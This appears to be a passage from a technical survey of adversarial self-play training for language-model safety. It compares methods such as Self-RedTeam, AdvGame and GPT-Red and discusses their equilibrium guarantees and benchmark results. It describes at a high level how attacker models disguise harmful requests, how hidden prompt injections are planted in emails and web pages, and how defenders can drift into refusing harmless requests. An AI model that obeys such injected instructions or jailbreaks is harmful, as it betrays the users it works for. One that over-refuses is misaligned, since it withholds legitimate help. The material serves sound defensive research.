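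None of these methods has a worst-case bound for language models. The gradient formula describes one training step, and Wichers and colleagues' formula predicts behaviour in ordinary use, not under the most damaging prompt a user could find. Africa and Holmes searched for such prompts with a gradient-based attack that had access to the model's parameters. On the sports task, the attack found no prompt that worked on Qwen. Compared with the same attack after English inoculation, it brought back about half as much of the fault on OLMo and nearly as much on Gemma.

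## Whether zero-sum or general-sum play makes language models safer

Africa and Holmes searched for damaging prompts after training. The search can also happen during training, with a second language model writing the attacks. This attacker model rewrites requests until the defender model gives a harmful reply, and the defender model learns from its failures. This is adversarial training with text instead of images, and researchers again disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum or general-sum.

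### Two models and a judge

One round of training usually goes as follows:

1. Draw a seed request from a dataset that contains both harmful and harmless ones.
2. The attacker rewrites the request to disguise it, without changing what it asks for.
3. The defender replies, seeing only the rewritten prompt.
4. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the reply. It may also check that the rewrite still asks for the same thing.
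5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rewrites more likely for the attacker, and high-scoring replies more likely for the defender.

The check in step 4 serves as the perturbation budget because it stops the attacker from turning one request into another. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps both models' text readable.

The methods differ in how they assign the roles of attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. Training took 44–48% longer than with fixed attacks because the model had to write new ones throughout. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models and freezes each one while the other learns. It first fine-tunes the attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies,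 because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, which also uses two models but updates both in every step.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Self-RedTeam comes with a proof about where a zero-sum game ends up. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, restate the game as follows. Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's reply and r(x, y) the defender's reward, between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply earns −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0 whatever the prompt. The attacker earns −r. With π_A and π_D for the two models' probabilities, they solve

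$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Liu, Jiang and colleagues proved that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's expected reward is at least 0 on every prompt. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If its expected reward on one prompt were negative, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below 0, so the two models wouldn't be at an equilibrium. The guarantee includes prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium. It depends on the game being zero-sum, because an attacker with other goals might have no reason to switch to a prompt on which the defender fails.

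A defender with an expected reward of 0 can still give harmful replies. Suppose that, on some prompt, a helpful and safe reply earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1. A defender that gives each half the time has an expected reward of 0 on that prompt. This can happen at a Nash equilibrium if the attacker never sends the prompt, because improving the reply would then not increase the defender's reward in the game.

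Wen and colleagues close this gap by treating the game as sequential. Their equilibrium, known as subgame perfect, requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. If a safe fallback with a reward of at least 0 exists for every prompt, then

$$r_D(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every reply } y \text{ with } \pi_D^*(y\mid x)>0$$

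so every reply that the defender might produce is safe, not just the average one. The attacker's reward plays no part in the proof, which means that the result holds in general-sum games too. It holds because the definition already requires best replies everywhere, and an unsafe reply can't be the best one when a safe one is available.

Both results assume that the judge never mistakes an unsafe reply for a safe one, that refusing never has a negative reward, and that training reaches the equilibrium. They also cover only the prompts that the game allows. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is generally out of reach for language models, so their alternating updates only approximate it. (Alternating best replies failed to converge even for some linear classifiers.)

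The penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens the guarantee further. Paulus and colleagues derive the best defender under this penalty. With π_ref for the starting model, R for the defender's reward and β for the penalty's strength,

$$\pi_D^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every reply the starting model could give therefore keeps some probability. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to refuse or to give a harmful reply, and refusing earns 1 more reward than the harmful reply. With β = 0.1, the best defender still gives about one harmful reply for every 22,000 refusals. That rate may be acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee that every reply will be safe.

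### When refusing costs nothing

La Malfa and colleagues object that safety alone is too easy to achieve, because a model that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium. A small payoff table shows when this happens. It gives the defender's reward under three possible schemes:

| Request | Reply | Safety only | Safety and a bonus for helping | Safety and a cost for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
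| Harmful | Answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refuse | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

If only safety counts, refusing is never worse than answering, so nothing discourages a model from refusing everything. With either the bonus or the penalty, answering a harmless request is better than refusing it by 0.5, so the best reply depends on the request.

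The bonus and the penalty still lead to different zero-sum games. With the bonus, a harmless request can only benefit the defender, so an attacker that is free to choose sends only harmful ones. A defender that refuses everything then gets a reward of 0 and can't do better. A perfect defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, also gets 0 against this attacker. Both defenders are at equilibrium, and they receive the same rewards in training.

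Once refusing a harmless request carries a penalty of 0.5, the attacker can gain that much by sending harmless requests to a defender that always refuses. If the defender can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, it would do better to answer the harmless ones, so always refusing is no longer an equilibrium. But a refusal can now have a negative reward, which breaks an assumption of the safety proof. Suppose the attacker disguises its requests perfectly and a share q of them are harmful. Answering earns −q on average and refusing earns −0.5(1 − q), so the defender should refuse once q exceeds one third. When q is exactly one third, both replies lose a third of a point on average, so no defender can reach an expected reward of 0.

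MAGIC's reward avoids this conflict. It is the sum of two parts, one for safety and one that is positive when the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. If the parts are worth 1 and 0.5, refusing a harmless request earns 0.5 and answering it safely earns 1.5. Refusing never earns a negative reward, but a defender that recognises a harmless request earns more by answering it safely. This equilibrium requires the best reply to every prompt, which rules out always refusing.

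The always-refuse equilibrium also seems to matter less in practice than in theory. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seed requests out of their analysis, but half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are harmless. An attacker that has to preserve the seeds' meaning can't send only harmful requests, although refusing everything could still be the best policy if the attacker disguised the harmful ones perfectly. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, the Self-RedTeam versions of three Qwen models answered at least 99% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, a dataset of requests written to resemble attacks.

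### One model in both roles

La Malfa and colleagues have a separate objection to Self-RedTeam, that sharing parameters weakens the attacker. When one model with parameters θ plays both roles, each exchange contributes an update in the direction

$$r(x,y)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x)\Big)$$

If the defence succeeded and r is positive, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the failed attack less likely. If the attack succeeded, the update makes the unsafe reply less likely and the attack more likely. Each change helps one role, but both are made to the same weights, so training one role also alters the other. We can't tell from the formula alone whether this hurts, because the effect depends on whether the two gradients point in similar directions.

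Their experiments test this more directly. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, their alternative, keeps the zero-sum reward but freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each role. Across 100 harmful requests to the original Qwen2.5 models, the resulting attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers.

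Stronger attackers didn't reliably produce safer defenders, however. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each defender:

| Qwen2.5 model | WildJailbreak, original | WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak, separate adapters | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, Self-RedTeam | HarmBench, separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
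| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters helped the smallest model a great deal, made little difference to the middle one and did somewhat worse than Self-RedTeam on the largest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separation, because Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model while the adapters add only a few per cent to its parameters. Some adapter runs collapsed and produced nonsense, such as long strings of exclamation marks.

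### Rewarding the attacker for the right failure

AdvGame separates the roles and also changes the attacker's reward. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should answer harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with a "deflection", safe information on a related subject. An attacker that earns the negative of the defender's reward succeeds whenever the defender does badly, even if its reply is gibberish.

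They therefore swap the two criteria instead of changing the sign. On a harmful request, the attacker earns more when the defender complies, and on a harmless one it earns more when the defender deflects. Suppose a judge scores compliance and deflection from 0 to 10:

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
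| Deflection | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gets the same reward for a harmful answer as for gibberish, while the AdvGame attacker is rewarded only for the harmful answer. BETA had a similar purpose for image classifiers, since its attacker searched for actual errors instead of a high loss.

If the defender never replied with gibberish, its reward and the AdvGame attacker's would always add up to 10. The game would then be equivalent to a zero-sum one, because a constant total doesn't affect either player's choices. The new payoffs therefore matter only for replies that are neither a proper answer nor a proper deflection. How often such replies help a zero-sum attacker also depends on the judge, because a judge that checks only for harm would count gibberish as safe.

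One round of AdvGame goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of each seed request, and the judge discards any that have changed its meaning.
2. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version.
3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, by compliance if the seed is harmless and by deflection if it is harmful.
4. The judge compares the two attacks by the better reply to each, using the opposite criterion.
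5. Each model learns to favour the winner of each pair over the loser.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation, a way of learning from comparisons without a numerical reward. For a winning reply y_w and a losing reply y_l, the defender minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

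where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the starting model. A slowly moving average of each model's parameters writes the text for the next round, and the averaged models are also the final product.

The table compares AdvGame with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. DAN is a collection of user-shared jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the model under test. PAIR writes readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's gradients and can produce unreadable ones. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness. In the last two rows, higher is better.

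| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR attacks that succeeded | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
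| GCG attacks that succeeded | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame let through far fewer readable attacks than Self-RedTeam in most of these tests, and its models became more useful on Arena-Hard. It had no clear advantage against GCG, which is consistent with training against an attacker that wrote only natural language. On Llama, it did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN and refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute these refusals to a weaker attacker that produced too few difficult harmless prompts for the defender to learn from.

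A defender can also get comparable safety without a game between language models. Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. A closely related Llama model trained this way let through 5.8% of WildJailbreak attacks and no DAN attacks, and answered 68% of the harmless requests. But it scored only 20.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.0 for AdvGame.

### What changed besides the payoffs

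AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoffs, but also in its separate models, its pairwise judge, its learning algorithm and its moving average. Paulus and colleagues removed several of these from the Qwen version in turn:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
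| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| Numerical rewards and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |

Without the moving average, AdvGame kept its general-sum payoffs but did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, so the payoffs alone can't explain AdvGame's lead. An untrained attacker also worked nearly as well as a trained one on HarmBench, although training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak.

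The GRPO version comes closest to testing the effect of the payoffs. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies. This version uses numerical rewards, as Self-RedTeam does, and differs from it mainly in using general-sum payoffs and separate models. It was safer than Self-RedTeam in all three tests. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play had separated the roles under zero-sum payoffs without a consistent gain at this model size, so the payoffs may explain some of the improvement. That inference is weak, because the two projects used different judges and trained different parts of the model. On Llama, the GRPO version let through 1.5% of WildJailbreak attacks, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests.

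Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the model is the same. Paulus and colleagues measured a 69.6% success rate for WildJailbreak attacks on the original Qwen2.5-7B, while La Malfa and colleagues measured 89.7%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9%. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements the papers report. The judge used in training also affects results. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues replaced Self-RedTeam's judge with a newer one and changed nothing else, 8 of 11 safety measures improved.

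Bullwinkel and colleagues' own method, AdvGRPO, shows how this can mislead. It trains the attacker and defender in turn and gives them opposite rewards on harmful requests. The defender also earns a separate reward for helping with harmless requests, which don't involve the attacker. After training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the defender answered 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare this with 81.2% for AdvGame, a figure they took from Paulus and colleagues. But the original model scored 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation and 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues', so neither method changed the score much.

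Results also vary widely between runs. Over three runs of AdvGRPO with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the average success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When the attacker started without prior training, the average was 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Comparing methods on a single run each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

A clean test would change only the attacker's reward, from negated to swapped, and keep the models, requests, judge, algorithm and amount of computation the same. It would repeat each version several times and measure both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests. None of AdvGame's ablations makes that change alone, and neither Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play nor AdvGRPO isolates it.

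### Self-play at OpenAI

The largest published example mixes the two kinds of payoff. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model. The attacker's main task is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads while it works, such as an email or web page. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before it submits one.

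For prompt injections, the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden instructions, and the defender earns one if it ignores them and finishes its original task. If the defender ignores them but fails at the task, neither earns a reward, so the game is general-sum. For jailbreaks, the attacker tries to raise a harmfulness score that the defender tries to lower, which is close to zero-sum.

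In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that learned alongside the defender with attackers that stayed fixed. Defenders became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when the attacker kept learning, even when the fixed attacker could refine its attacks by querying the defender. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. If the two models had been cycling, as the linear classifiers did, later attackers would have lost the ability to beat some earlier defenders.

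OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios left out of training, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. A different attacker might do better, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people, after a correction for one grading error. In tests with stronger attacks or unfamiliar kinds of task, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results support training against an attacker that adapts, but they don't show which payoffs to give it.

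### Attackers that repeat themselves

All these games tend to reward an attack for succeeding but not for being new, so an attacker that finds one reliable trick can keep using it until the defender learns to resist it. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and they suggest that this is why their defender still let through about a quarter of the DAN attacks, which look different from the attacker's requests.

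Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the effect with another defender and measured it. For each harmful behaviour b, the attacker writes eight attacks, and a separate model converts each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Let d_b be the average distance between these lists. The measure is then

$$\text{diversity retained}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

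After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, attacks in the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 141% and 166% of its original level, so a short experiment could have pointed to the opposite conclusion. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the stated confidence intervals less reliable. In every run, the attacker earned a reward only for success, so the experiment can't show whether a different reward would have kept its attacks varied.

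A narrow attacker is a problem for the equilibrium guarantees, which cover every prompt the game allows, because a defender that trains on a few kinds of attack has little chance to learn the best reply to the others. OpenAI's researchers also saw their attacker narrow when it faced a single defender. Against several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to tailor its attacks to each one, and an attack that worked on one defender often failed on another.

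Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that encourage variety in the attacker's choice of words, but the attacker kept using much the same strategies. They propose, but haven't tested, a separate reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones. This reward would make the game general-sum, because the attacker could gain from a new strategy even when the defender resisted it. It could also make the game positive-sum in training, if the wider range of attacks better prepared the defender for real ones.
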